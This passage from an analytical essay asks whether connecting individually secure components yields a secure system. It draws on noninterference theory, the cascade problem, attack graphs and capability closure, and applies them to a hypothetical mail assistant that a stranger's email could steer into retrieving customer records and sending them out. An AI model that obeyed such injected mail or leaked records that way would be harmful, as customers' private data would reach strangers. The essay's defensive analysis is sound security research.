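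The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related argument in *Normal Accidents*, which attributes certain accidents to a combination of interactive complexity, in which parts affect each other in ways operators don't expect, and tight coupling, in which one event leads to the next with little chance to intervene. The mail assistant is tightly coupled because it can go from reading a message to sending out records before any employee notices. Requiring approval before it sends anything would loosen the coupling. Perrow thought systems with both features would have accidents sooner or later, whereas Leveson thinks better analysis can prevent many of them.

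Leveson's account differs from the flow view mainly in that it includes more in the system. A diagram of data flows shows the inbox, the model and the tools. Leveson would add the managers who approved the assistant, the employees who use it and the pressures on both. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), which applies her ideas, describes an oil refinery in Texas City where assessments found that the culture discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to their superiors. The paper lists this culture, unclear responsibility and weak corporate oversight among the causes of the loss there, and a diagram of the refinery's pipes would not have shown them.

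Leveson also considers how the controls that protect a system can weaken over the years, or fail to keep up with changes elsewhere, until a small error is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose the company first built an assistant that only summarised mail. A year later, another team connected the customer database to save time, and then someone added the sending tool because employees were tired of copying out replies. Each reviewer would have seen one reasonable change. A flow diagram would show the resulting dangerous route, and Leveson's approach would help explain why nobody stopped it.

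Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the gap in responsibility between agent protocols to the program that connects them. That program often makes the most important security decisions, but usually neither protocol's security rules cover it.

This wider view is hard to test. If managers, culture and history are all part of the system, almost any breach will have a cause somewhere in their interactions, and it is hard to imagine evidence against the theory. The component view has the same problem if every part that could have stopped a breach counts as a cause. This is less of a problem for Leveson because she wants to prevent accidents, and a long list of contributing factors gives engineers more to work on. But such a list doesn't show whether a particular breach came from a component or a connection. The flow view is better suited to that question because it identifies a specific route,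 which engineers can cut to see whether the harm still occurs.

### Whether "emergent" only means "unexpected"

Rushby is sceptical of the word "emergent", although he finds it useful in some contexts. He applies "emergent misbehavior" to failures "not predicted from their components, interactions, or design", but decides that "unexpected" would probably be more accurate. One of his examples is the traffic jam, which looks emergent to someone who models each car separately. If the modeller learns that cars in heavy traffic can't overtake and must brake, and adds that rule, the model predicts jams even though the traffic hasn't changed.

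He therefore suspects that all emergent misbehaviour results from ignorance of what the system must achieve, how its components can behave or how they can interact. The company with the mail assistant could have been ignorant of any of these. Perhaps nobody wrote down who was allowed to receive a record, or nobody knew that the model might follow instructions in mail, or nobody noticed that it could both look up records and send them.

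This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks an emergent risk must be surprising, but the no-fault, no-local-test and no-local-fix claims don't require surprise. If an engineer maps the whole route and predicts the leak, and the company launches the assistant anyway, the leak will surprise nobody. Even so, the no-fault and no-local-test claims will still be true of the three tools.

The mail assistant does not support the claim that there is no local fix, but Xu's joined network of 100 machines does, at least for single machines. Removing one machine only reduces λ from 99 to 98, and defenders would have to remove 40 to get it below the threshold of 60. The network is also entirely predictable, since defenders can calculate this before any attack begins. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves, for agents modelled as programs, that a group can run a dangerous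 program in pieces although no member ever requests a dangerous program.

Rushby's question does cast doubt on the no-prediction claim, but many people who hold the path view don't make that claim. Willison and Meta expect builders to recognise dangerous combinations before an attack. The *STPA Handbook* says that analysts can find "unknown unknowns" early in development. This is nearly the opposite of the no-prediction claim, although the handbook is promoting its own method. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that arises from the interaction of components and that nobody can deduce from single components. This leaves open whether someone who knew all the interactions could deduce it. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, go only slightly further and say that the risks are hard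 to predict. They also estimate the system's risk from the risks of its components, which would make little sense if the two were unrelated.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) come closer to claiming that the risk cannot be predicted. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, they write that shared memory and delegated authority make the security surface "behavioral and emergent rather than structural and bounded". If that is right, a map of the structure will miss much of the risk. But they identified 193 main threats by giving a generative AI model written descriptions of the components and connections in such systems, having it propose threats, and asking an expert to review them. If these threats are real, descriptions of the structure revealed a lot of risk.

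*TrinityGuard* (2026), a framework for protecting groups of agents, lists six risks that "cannot be attributed to any single agent or channel". In group hallucination, for example, agents confirm each other's made-up claims, and the confirmations look like independent agreement. But the list also includes cascading failures, which can begin with one agent's error, so investigators could attribute at least some of them to that agent. And a risk that doesn't belong to any single channel may still follow from all the channels together, as the attack's persistence does in Xu's network.

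A more defensible version of the claim is that predicting a system's failures from its parts takes a lot of work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures in groups of agents often need time to appear and spread, so question-and-answer tests generally miss them. It recommends setting up the agents as the company plans to deploy them and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. This resembles what Rushby calls weak emergence, where the behaviour of the whole can be worked out from its parts, but only by simulation. Builders can check whether their system is like this by listing the failures they expect from the diagram before they run the simulation.

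## Whether joining secure parts gives a secure whole: the results on noninterference

For simple enough machines, researchers can use proofs instead of simulations. In the 1980s, designers of computers that held secrets at several classification levels hoped to verify each program separately and then trust the assembled system. This works only if combining programs that each meet the definition of "secure" always produces a system that also meets it, and one very natural definition turned out not to guarantee this.

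### What noninterference requires

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed noninterference in 1982. They considered systems with "high" users, who may see secrets, and "low" users, who may not. The systems are deterministic, which means that the inputs completely determine the outputs. Let α be a sequence of inputs from both kinds of user, let purge(α) be the same sequence without the high users' inputs, and let low(α) be what low users see when the system receives α. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every α:

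low(α) = low(purge(α))

Noninterference requires that low users see exactly what they would have seen if the high users had done nothing. A machine that doubles each number a low user enters meets this requirement, but one that adds the latest secret number to the low user's number doesn't, because removing the secret input changes the sum.

The older Bell-LaPadula model instead restricts access, letting a program read only information at or below its own security level and write only at or above that level. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, point out that some programs need an exemption. A file server, for example, has to read and write files at every level, and the model contains no standard for judging whether such a program is safe. Noninterference could serve as one. It also covers Trojan horses, programs that do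 something useful while secretly passing information to an accomplice. Recognising a Trojan horse by inspection may be impossible, so the aim is a system that stays secure even if it contains one.

Many real systems are not deterministic, because several programs run at once and their timing varies. For these, Brackin and colleagues use a broader condition by Sutherland called deducibility security. It requires that nothing a low user might observe rules out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

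### Why a single run cannot show a leak

Suppose a log shows that a system received the secret bit 1 and then displayed the public bit 1. Nobody can tell from this log whether the system leaks the secret, because that depends on what it could have displayed if the secret had been 0.

Suppose a system takes a secret bit and displays a random public bit. Its four possible runs, with the secret bit first, are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The system is secure because either public bit can appear with either secret. The specification allows any public bit, so a programmer could implement it by copying the secret bit. Only (0,0) and (1,1) would remain, and users who see only the display could read the secret from it, even though both runs were also possible in the secure system.

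McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving*, proves that noninterference and related requirements are not properties of individual runs. If they were, a system would be secure whenever each of its runs was acceptable, so removing runs could never make it insecure, but in fact it can. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later named such requirements hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system has it if the system's whole set of runs is one of those sets.

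Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport had already worked out a general method for deriving what a whole program does from what its parts do, but it covers only properties of individual runs, so, as McLean notes, it can't be applied directly to secrecy. Secrecy is the kind of property that, as Xu mentions, one can verify only by comparing several runs. A transcript in which the mail assistant sends a stranger an apparently harmless reply doesn't show whether the reply would have been different if a customer's record had been different.

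### Two machines that leak only together

Daryl McCullough showed in 1987 that connecting secure systems can produce an insecure one, and he returned to the problem in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). The report by Brackin and colleagues, including McCullough, contains a simple version of the problem with two machines.

Machine A receives secret messages and can also send them at any time. It sends the public signal "stop", which can also come at any time, and then outputs "odd" or "even", depending on the total number of secret messages it had received and sent before "stop". Machine B works in the same way, except that it receives "stop" from outside instead of sending it.

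Neither machine leaks when it runs alone. After receiving one secret message, A outputs "odd" if it sends none and "even" if it sends one. Both outputs are also possible if A receives no secret message, so a low user who sees "odd" can't tell whether A received one.

Now an engineer connects the machines so that each sends its secret messages to the other, and A also sends its "stop" to B. High users outside can still send secret inputs to either machine.

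| System | Secret inputs from outside | Secret messages the machines send | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0 | even | – |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | odd | – |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | odd | – |
| A alone | 1 | 1 | even | – |
| A and B connected | 0 | 0 | even | even |
| A and B connected | 0 | 1 | odd | odd |
| A and B connected | 1 (to A) | 0 | odd | even |
| A and B connected | 1 (to A) | 1 | even | odd |

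When no secret input arrives from outside, the outputs always match. A low user who sees one "odd" and one "even" therefore knows that a high user has done something.

The arithmetic is short. Let m be the number of messages that pass between the machines, and let a and b be the numbers of outside inputs to A and B. A counts m + a and B counts m + b. The two counts differ by a − b, so the outputs disagree exactly when the total number of outside inputs is odd. The number m has dropped out. While the machines were separate, the messages each one sent served as noise that hid its inputs. After the connection, both machines count the same noise, and the low user can cancel it by comparing the two outputs. (This assumes that messages arrive instantly, so that none is still on its way when A sends "stop".)

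Both machines meet deducibility security, and the system made from them does not. For that property, the no-fault claim is a theorem.

The low user learns only whether a number is odd, but Brackin and colleagues warn that people can combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one. McLean calculates the size of a leak in a related example of McCullough's. Two machines process secret jobs, and each passes its finished jobs to the other. When a "cancel" signal arrives, a machine with no job waiting outputs "nothing to cancel" half the time. McLean supposes that each machine works much faster than a Trojan horse can send it jobs. A machine running alone then never has a job waiting, so the Trojan horse can't affect how often the message appears, and the machine's capacity to carry secrets is zero.

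In the joined system, a job that leaves one machine enters the other. If the Trojan horse floods the system with jobs, the two machines never both output "nothing to cancel". If it blocks all jobs, both do so a quarter of the time. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per symbol, although his probabilities give closer to 0.16. A Trojan horse would need roughly six symbols to pass on one secret bit, which a computer could send quickly.

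### A property that survives connection

McCullough's solution was to set a stricter requirement for each machine. Machine B has a weakness that deducibility security allows. A secret message alone doesn't determine B's output, because B can send another message and change the count back. But if "stop" arrives immediately after the secret message, B has no time to do so. A secret message followed by "stop" therefore has a different effect from "stop" alone.

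Restrictiveness rules this out. Call two states of a machine equivalent, written σ₁ ≈ σ₂, if they differ only in secret information, and call two sequences of events equivalent if they contain the same public events in the same order. A machine is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

1. It accepts any input in any state.
2. If σ₁ ≈ σ₂, and the machine receives equivalent inputs in the two states, it can end up in equivalent states.
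3. If σ₁ ≈ σ₂, and the machine can produce some outputs from σ₁, it can produce equivalent outputs from σ₂ and again end up in an equivalent state.

Machine B fails this test. A secret message is equivalent to no message, since neither contains a public event. By the second condition, B's state after an odd number of secret messages must therefore be equivalent to its state after an even number. Receiving the same "stop" in either state must then lead to equivalent states. But B then outputs "odd" in one case and "even" in the other, which violates the third condition. This is less of a problem for A, because it controls when it sends "stop" and can always send another secret message first.

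McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, presents restrictiveness as a property that a joined system always has if its parts have it. Brackin and colleagues prove this in their report by considering what happens when one machine sends something to the other. The state of the joined system is a pair of states, one for each machine, and two pairs are equivalent if both halves are. If the first machine can produce an output from one state, it can produce an equivalent output from any equivalent state. The second machine therefore receives equivalent inputs in the two cases and, by the second condition, moves to equivalent states. The pairs remain equivalent, so low users still see nothing that depends on the secret. The argument works because each machine's guarantee covers every secret input it could receive, including those its partner sends.

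For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer considered, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same property, so connecting machines that meet their original definition gives a system that also meets it. This stopped being guaranteed when researchers extended the definition to systems that can behave in more than one way.

Restrictiveness is stronger than necessary, which makes it harder to verify. Johnson and Thayer found a weaker property, forward correctability, that also holds for the whole system when parts that have it are connected. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, weakened it further and proved that the resulting property is still preserved. A builder would usually prefer the weakest such property, since it allows more designs and is easier to prove.

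### Which connections are safe

A builder can also keep the original property and restrict the wiring. McLean studied three ways to connect two systems. In a product, the systems run side by side without communicating. In a cascade, the output of one becomes the input of the other. With feedback, the second system also sends output back to the first. A product preserves all the properties McLean considers, but cascades and feedback differ:

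| Property | Requirement | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible secret history can occur with any possible public history | Preserved | Preserved |
| Noninference | Removing all secret events from a run leaves a possible run | Preserved | Preserved |
| Generalised noninterference | Any change to the secret inputs is consistent with the same public events, if secret outputs may change too | Preserved | Not always |

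McCullough's original example didn't show which connection was responsible, but McLean concludes that "feedback is the culprit". Security properties of this kind require certain runs to exist, so that a low user always has an innocent explanation for what he sees. In a cascade, the first system's output must be acceptable to the second. With feedback, the second system's reply must also match what the first one received, throughout the run. This rules out many combinations of runs, which may include those that provided an innocent explanation.

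Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting components preserves noninterference when there is no feedback. They also found a way to preserve it when there is feedback. According to Mantel, the designer adds a delay to every feedback loop that carries secret events. The delay holds each message until after the next public event.

The delay would repair the parity machines. Suppose the delay holds B's messages until A has sent "stop", and a low user then sees "odd" from A and "even" from B. An outside secret input could explain this, but so could a run without one. In that run, A sends B one message and counts one, while B counts that message and one that it sent into the delay, which makes two. The machines no longer count the same messages, so the low user can't tell from the mismatch whether there was a secret input.

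*How and why feedback composition fails* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1996) shows that if every component satisfies generalised noninterference, only feedback between two components can break it for the system. A loop that passes through at least three components is safe even without an added delay. Mantel calls this result astonishing, but he obtains it from his own theorem too.

Separability survives every kind of connection in the table, but it is stricter than secrecy requires. McLean notes that it does not let low events affect high events at all. A system that copies public activity into a secret audit log therefore fails, even though the log reveals nothing to low users. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, define a "perfect security property" that allows such a log. They prove that this property survives connection, and that any weaker property would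 let some information flow from high users to low ones. But like the other properties, it concerns only which runs are possible, not how likely they are.

Mantel also shows that a system can gain security properties through composition. A component that never handles secrets, or never takes part in anything low users can see, satisfies many of the conditions trivially. A builder could connect an unverified program to the secret side of a system, as long as the program takes no direct part in public events. Mantel combines these trivial facts with what the builder has proved about the other components to show that, in some designs, the whole system satisfies a further condition on secret events that come immediately before public ones. The builder doesn't have to verify this condition separately for any component or for the whole system. Someone who saw the finished system only from outside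 wouldn't know that the condition held.

### The conditions that tools and protocols use

Programmers who use security tools may be relying on a condition that isn't preserved when components are connected. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld (2014), in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, studied progress-insensitive noninterference, which Jif, JSFlow, SPARK Examiner and several other practical tools enforce. This condition prevents secrets from changing the content of public output but lets them affect whether the program makes progress. A stricter condition would make it difficult to write loops whose length depends on a secret.

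Two small programs that read the same secret bit show the weakness. The first prints "a" if the bit is 1 and otherwise loops forever. The second prints "b" if the bit is 0 and otherwise loops forever. Each program can print only one thing, so the secret affects only whether it appears. But if a computer runs both programs and gives each a fair share of time, the secret determines the content of the public output, which is "a" when the bit is 1 and "b" when it is 0.

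Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove that fair parallel composition can break the condition in this way. An unfair scheduler helps because it might leave either program waiting forever, so silence is always possible, and silence doesn't conflict with any output. Few people would want to rely on this for security, however. Parallel composition preserves the stricter progress-sensitive condition, which also forbids leaks through progress, with or without fairness.

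Cryptographers faced a similar problem with protocols that lose their security in concurrent use, one of Xu's examples of emergence. Ran Canetti's universal composability (2001) builds the rest of the system into the definition. It starts from an ideal functionality F, an imaginary trusted party that does the job perfectly. A protocol π securely realises F if, for every adversary A, there is a simulator S such that, for every environment Z:

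EXEC(π, A, Z) ≈ EXEC(F, S, Z)

Here EXEC is what Z outputs after interacting with the protocol or the ideal functionality, and ≈ means that no feasible computation can tell the two cases apart, except with negligible probability. The environment Z stands for everything else that might be running. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can communicate with the adversary throughout. The simulator reproduces, against the ideal functionality, whatever an adversary can do to the real protocol.

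A protocol that meets this definition can replace F inside any larger protocol. The proof treats the larger protocol as part of the environment, which the definition already covers. As with restrictiveness, the part has to meet a demanding condition before anyone knows which system it will be used in. Some tasks can't meet it. Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved in 2001 that two parties can't achieve it for commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, without some trusted arrangement made in advance.

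### What the theorems settle about faulty parts

Whether the security of the whole reduces to that of the parts depends on which property the parts have to meet, so people who blame components and people who blame connections can both cite McCullough's results. If machines A and B have to meet deducibility security, neither is faulty, and testing either one for that property will not predict the leak. If the same machines, wired the same way, have to meet restrictiveness, B is faulty, and analysing B alone can show this.

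The hookup theorem gives the component view a rule it otherwise lacks, one that requires some part to prevent the breach. A builder creates this rule by requiring every part to be restrictive. If the system then leaks secrets through its modelled inputs and outputs, at least one part must have violated the rule. But the builder has to adopt the rule before the breach, because it would be unfair to blame B's supplier for not meeting a requirement that nobody had set.

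The theorems give less support to the other claims about emergent risk. In the parity example, replacing B or cutting the channel from B back to A would stop the leak, so the claim that no local fix exists is false there. The claim that the risk cannot be predicted is also false there, because the leak follows from the descriptions of the two machines and their connections. An engineer would need those descriptions to predict it, since a wiring diagram would show the loop between A and B but not that both machines count the same messages.

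Builders often don't have such descriptions. Mantel points out that vendors may be unwilling to reveal how their products work, which is one reason to want properties that builders can rely on without looking inside. The security properties of most commercial components are much less precise than restrictiveness. *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies* reports that attackers have exploited interactions between individually secure components in web browsers, network protocols and system software. In *On Adversary Models and Compositional Security*, Datta, Franklin and colleagues use logic to derive a system's security from properties of its components, and describe successes in explaining and predicting attacks. But *Information-Flow Interfaces* (2020) described the science of designing secure systems from parts as "in its infancy", despite impressive progress on verifying individual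 components.

### Whether a language model could meet a property that composes

None of these theorems is about language models, so applying them to an agent is an inference. The natural test for the mail assistant is whether customer records can affect what a stranger sees.

Deducibility security is useless for testing whether a language model leaks secret records. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so if the harness samples from all of them, no reply is strictly impossible, whatever the records contain. A stranger who sees a reply can therefore never completely rule out any record, and the model passes even if it prints the correct record 99 times out of 100. A useful condition must require that changing the secret doesn't change the probability of any public output.

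A model with the record in its context probably can't meet this condition exactly, because nothing in the way it predicts text keeps the record from affecting what it writes to a stranger. Training can make it refuse to disclose the contents, but the wording of the refusal may still depend on them. For example, "I can't share that customer's balance" suggests that the customer exists and has a balance.

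A builder might settle for an approximate guarantee. Suppose that between any two contexts that differ only in their secrets, the probability of any public result of one call to the model differs by at most ε. Then over k calls, the probability of any overall public result differs by at most kε. This guarantee does compose, but it weakens with each call. If ε is 0.001, the limit after a hundred calls is 10 percentage points.

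The difficulty is that the condition must hold for "every pair of contexts", just as Canetti's definition covers "every environment". A test suite, like the audits that *PACE* discusses, covers only a sample of contexts. A model that resists 94% of attacks in a test could still fail almost every time in a context that the testers didn't try. Testing alone therefore seems unlikely to establish a small ε for a current model.

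The results on wiring are also hard to apply to agents. An agent is a feedback loop, so theorems that assume no feedback don't apply to it. The result about loops of three components doesn't fit either, because the harness between the model and the tool exchanges messages in both directions with each of them, which creates two loops of two components. That result also requires every component to satisfy generalised noninterference, which, like deducibility security, ignores probabilities.

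A more promising approach is to enforce security entirely outside the model. Brackin and colleagues show that an untrusted program is automatically restrictive if it has a fixed security level, receives only information at or below that level, and sends only to recipients at or above it. Even a Trojan horse can't leak secrets to low users under these rules. The same reasoning should apply to a language model if the harness enforces the rules and leaves no other channel open. The model and its harness together are then the component that meets the composable property. Kolluri and colleagues describe labelling defences that apply a related idea to agents.

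For the mail assistant, the company could start a separate run of the model for each message and set the run's security level by the verified sender. A run that handles a stranger's message would have no access to customer records, so it couldn't reveal them even if the model obeyed the stranger completely. A run that handles a customer's message could read that customer's record and reply only to that customer or to authorised staff. This would protect the records from disclosure, but the company would need a matching rule about trust to protect them from a message that tells the model to delete them. The assistant also couldn't answer questions that require two customers' records unless the company added a trusted component to decide what to release. Someone would then have to verify that component, because the rules for untrusted programs wouldn't cover it.

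## Whether the risk can be calculated from a map of the connections

An engineer could not have found the leak between the two parity machines from a wiring diagram alone, without also knowing what each machine counted. For other risks, a diagram with a few labels is enough. The US Department of Defense encountered one such risk in the 1980s, when it was connecting computers it had approved separately.

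### The cascade problem

Officials approved each computer for a range of classification levels, accepting some risk that malicious software would move information from the top of the range to the bottom. They required stronger protection for computers with wider ranges because those are more attractive targets.

In 1987, the National Computer Security Center pointed out in its *Trusted Network Interpretation*, a guide to evaluating networks, that connections could undermine these approvals. Abrams, Child and colleagues (1990), in *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline*, explain the problem with two computers. Computer A holds Top Secret and Secret information, and computer B holds Secret and Confidential information. The link between them carries only Secret information, which both may handle. An attacker could then proceed as follows:

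1. A Trojan horse on computer A relabels some Top Secret information as Secret.
2. Computer A sends it to computer B as ordinary Secret information.
3. A Trojan horse on computer B relabels it as Confidential.

People with only Confidential clearance can now read Top Secret information, although officials never approved either computer for that range. Both computers followed the rule for links, which says that the receiving computer must be approved for the level of each message or a higher one. An administrator can check that rule by knowing only about neighbouring computers, but finding a cascade requires knowing the ranges of all the computers in the network. Abrams and colleagues write that whether the network meets a constraint against cascades is "no longer determinable locally".

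The example supports the claim that no test of a single component can reveal the risk better than it supports the claim that the risk can arise without a faulty component. Each computer fails to keep its two security levels apart during the attack, so each has a flaw, even though officials expected such flaws and accepted the risk.

The attacker also has to defeat two computers, which might be as hard as defeating one built for all three levels. Abrams and colleagues cite T. M. P. Lee's argument that two computers with the security grade B2 resist attack about as well as one with the next grade, B3, if their flaws are independent. But computers that run the same operating system probably share flaws. In *The Cascading Problem*, Millen (1991) therefore cautiously assumes that a series of computers is only as strong as the strongest one the attacker has to defeat.

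### Finding a cascade

In one of his examples, Millen assigns a risk of 2 to moving information from Top Secret to Secret, 1 to moving it from Secret to Confidential, and 3 to moving it from Top Secret to Confidential. Suppose each computer is just strong enough for its own range, so A has a strength of 2, B has a strength of 1, and the link between them has a strength of 0. The strength of the whole path is max(2, 0, 1) = 2, which is less than the risk of 3, so the network has a cascade. If the Department replaced either computer with one of strength 3, the cascade would disappear.

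In a larger network, an analyst can check every path with a standard method for finding the shortest route between places. The places on this map are pairs, each consisting of a computer and a level it holds. Let n be the number of pairs, and let P₀(i, j) be the strength of the direct step from pair i to pair j, or infinity if there is no such step. Then, for each k from 1 to n:

Pₖ(i, j) = min{Pₖ₋₁(i, j), max[Pₖ₋₁(i, k), Pₖ₋₁(k, j)]}

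The easiest route through the first k places either avoids place k or goes through it. If it goes through k, it is as hard as the harder of its two halves. The network has a cascade if the final difficulty for any pair of places is lower than the risk of moving information between their levels. The work grows with the cube of the number of places, so doubling that number multiplies the work by eight. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* presents a faster method. If the levels can be ranked in a single order, its running time grows only in proportion to the number of computers and links.

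A simpler test, the nesting condition, uses only the approved ranges. Sam Schaen of MITRE proposed it, and the 1987 guide included it. A network passes if, for every two computers, either the ranges share no level or one range contains the other. When the levels form a single order, a network that passes has no cascade. Computers A and B fail because their ranges overlap at Secret and neither contains the other. They would fail even if they were not connected, because the test does not take links into account, so a failure only means that the network needs a closer look.

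The nesting condition is less reliable when levels also include categories, such as separate projects. Millen describes three computers that pass the test and still have a cascade. The first lowers information about project A from Top Secret to Secret. The second raises it to a level that covers both projects A and B, which is allowed, so the attacker never has to defeat that computer. The third lowers it to Confidential information about project B. Leonard Monk found a stricter condition that deals with such cases, and Millen and Martin Schwartz published it in 1988. It requires any two ranges to be nested, entirely incomparable, or arranged so that every level in one is above every level in the other.

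Simplifying the map can also hide a cascade. Suppose a computer approved for Top Secret and Secret is linked to a stronger one approved for Top Secret, Secret and Confidential. This pair has no cascade, so an analyst might draw it as a single system approved for all three levels. If the analyst then adds a third computer, approved for Secret and Confidential, the new map shows no cascade even though there is one. An attacker can move information from Top Secret to Secret on the first computer, pass it through the strong computer as Secret, and move it to Confidential on the third, without having to defeat the strong computer.

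Millen proves that an analyst can treat a network as one system if every computer in it that handles several security levels is strong enough for the network's full range of levels. Something similar probably applies to agents. A company that has approved the mail assistant can't safely draw it as a single box on a larger map if doing so hides the inbox and the sending tool.

### Choosing a repair

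Once analysts have found the cascades, they still have to decide which links to cut, and this is much harder. Bistarelli, Foley and O'Sullivan (2005), in *A soft constraint-based approach to the cascade vulnerability problem*, give an example with five links, L1 to L5. There are four basic cascades, which use the following pairs of links:

- L1 and L2
- L2 and L3
- L3 and L4
- L4 and L5

Cutting either link in a pair stops the cascade that depends on that pair. An administrator can stop all four cascades by cutting L2 and L4. Cutting L1, L3 and L5 also stops all four, but it removes one more link than necessary, even though restoring any one of the three would bring a cascade back.

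With five links, anyone can find the best repair by trial and error, but in general the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and such a method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have none. *The Cascade Vulnerability problem* (Gritzalis and Spinellis, 1997) describes a version in which administrators upgrade computers instead of cutting links. Its difficulty comes from vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest points in a diagram that together touch every line. The five-link example has the same form, with links as the points and cascades as the lines.

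Bistarelli and colleagues offer a fast method that finds a set of links to cut, none of them unnecessary, though a smaller set may exist. The method starts from a list of all the cascades, which is itself NP-hard to produce (at least as difficult as the NP-complete problems). According to Gritzalis and Spinellis, some older methods avoid listing every cascade by reporting only one between any two points. An administrator who uses one of these methods may therefore have to repair the network and run the test again.

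The claim that the risk cannot be predicted is false for cascades, because an analyst with a full map of the connections can quickly find out whether the danger exists. Calculating the cheapest repair, however, may take too long.

### Attack graphs

Attackers on ordinary networks usually gain abilities one at a time. A flaw in a web server might give them a password, and the password might let them read a database. An attack graph maps these steps, showing which abilities each step requires and which it adds.

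These maps can become too large to analyse. If an attacker may or may not have each of 30 abilities, there are more than a billion possible combinations. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* makes this manageable by assuming that gaining one ability never means losing another, so the attacker never needs to backtrack. The analyst can then start with the attacker's initial abilities and keep adding whatever they make possible. With 30 abilities, there can be at most 30 additions. This reduces the work from exponential to polynomial in the number of abilities.

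The assumption that abilities never disappear isn't always true of agents. Meta's advice allows an agent to browse the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An analyst who relied on the assumption would still report a route by which private data could leave. This false alarm might lead the company to reject a safe design, but the assumption won't make the analyst miss a real route.

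### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, applies this kind of calculation to AI agents. Each rule in the model has the form (S, T), where S is a set of capabilities that an agent needs and T is the set that it gains once it has all of them. Starting from a set A, the analyst calculates:

- C₀ = A
- Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with every T whose S lies entirely within Cᵢ

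The calculation stops when a round adds nothing. The result, written cl(A), is the closure of A, and A is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

The mail assistant starts with three capabilities: reading strangers' mail, looking up records and sending mail. In the first round of the calculation, a rule might add that reading strangers' mail gives a stranger influence over the model. The second round combines this influence with the lookup tool, which lets the stranger choose which records are looked up. The third combines that choice with the sending tool and produces the forbidden result, in which a record reaches the stranger. If the company removes any of the three original capabilities, the calculation never reaches that result.

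Spera's central theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can combine into an unsafe one, and the proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. Suppose f is forbidden and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but together they can reach f. This supports the claim that testing each component separately can't rule out the risk. It counts against the claim that the risk can't be predicted, because anyone who has the rule can calculate the result.

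Spera argues that this failure can't occur in a map where each arrow starts from a single capability. That is correct within the model, but in it every agent can use every rule from the start. In practice, connecting two systems can add rules as well as capabilities. Bistarelli and colleagues give an example in which Alice is allowed to read Bob's files on one system and Clare is allowed to read Alice's files on another. If the two systems start sharing files, Clare may be able to read Bob's. Each step depends on only one permission, so a builder who looks only for joint requirements could miss the risk.

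The paper is a single-author preprint that mentions a provisional patent on its methods. Spera calls the theorem the first formal proof of its kind for AI capabilities, but concedes that the underlying mathematics isn't new. Researchers had already seen the same effect in systems of logical rules, and security specialists had spent decades studying attackers who combine privileges. Spera's main addition is a way to apply the idea to agents.

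The calculation is fast, taking time proportional to n + mk for n capabilities, m rules and at most k requirements in each rule. Spera proves that detecting capabilities that arise only through joint rules is P-complete, which suggests that dividing the work among many processors won't always speed it up much. The example with three capabilities is better evidence that separate audits of components are insufficient than the P-completeness result, which Spera offers as the explanation but which is about computing speed.

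Two of the paper's other claims appear to be wrong. One concerns minimally unsafe sets, which are unsafe but would become safe if they lost any one of their capabilities. Spera claims that recognising such a set is coNP-complete, which would make it about as hard as an NP-complete problem. But an analyst can calculate the closure of the whole set and then repeat the calculation with each capability left out. A set of ten capabilities takes 11 quick calculations. The claim could be true only if every NP-complete problem had a fast solution, which few computer scientists believe.

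Listing all the minimally unsafe sets can also be hard simply because there may be too many of them. Suppose a harmful result requires ten steps, and any one of three capabilities is enough for each step. The map needs only 31 rules, but it has more than 59,000 minimally unsafe sets. A company can check whether its own set of tools is safe without this list, by calculating the set's closure directly.

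The other doubtful claim is that capabilities have diminishing returns, so that a new capability never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. Spera's example contradicts this. Adding u₂ to an empty set gives one new capability, but adding it to a set that contains u₁ gives two, because u₁ and u₂ together also give f. The combination is dangerous because of these increasing returns. The error undermines a guarantee that Spera derives for choosing new capabilities one by one.

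Neither mistake affects the central theorem or the closure calculation. *Capability Safety as Datalog (2026)* proves that the calculation is equivalent to evaluating rules in a simple form of Datalog, a language for querying databases. The paper points out that Spera's method recalculates an agent's whole list of safe acquisitions whenever a rule changes. Datalog already has techniques for updating only the affected results, which would help a company whose employees often connect new tools.

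Spera also estimated how common joint requirements are. Of 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). An automated rule identified the requirements in ToolBench, and two people checked a tenth of the sample, with substantial agreement. Spera acknowledged that the rule could still count too many or too few, and planned to repeat the study on two other benchmarks.

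The benchmarks show that agents often need several things at once, so builders should use maps that can represent joint requirements. Most of these requirements are harmless. In Spera's travel example, an agent needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. The 42.6% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many agents have a dangerous combination of tools.

### How much connection a network can tolerate

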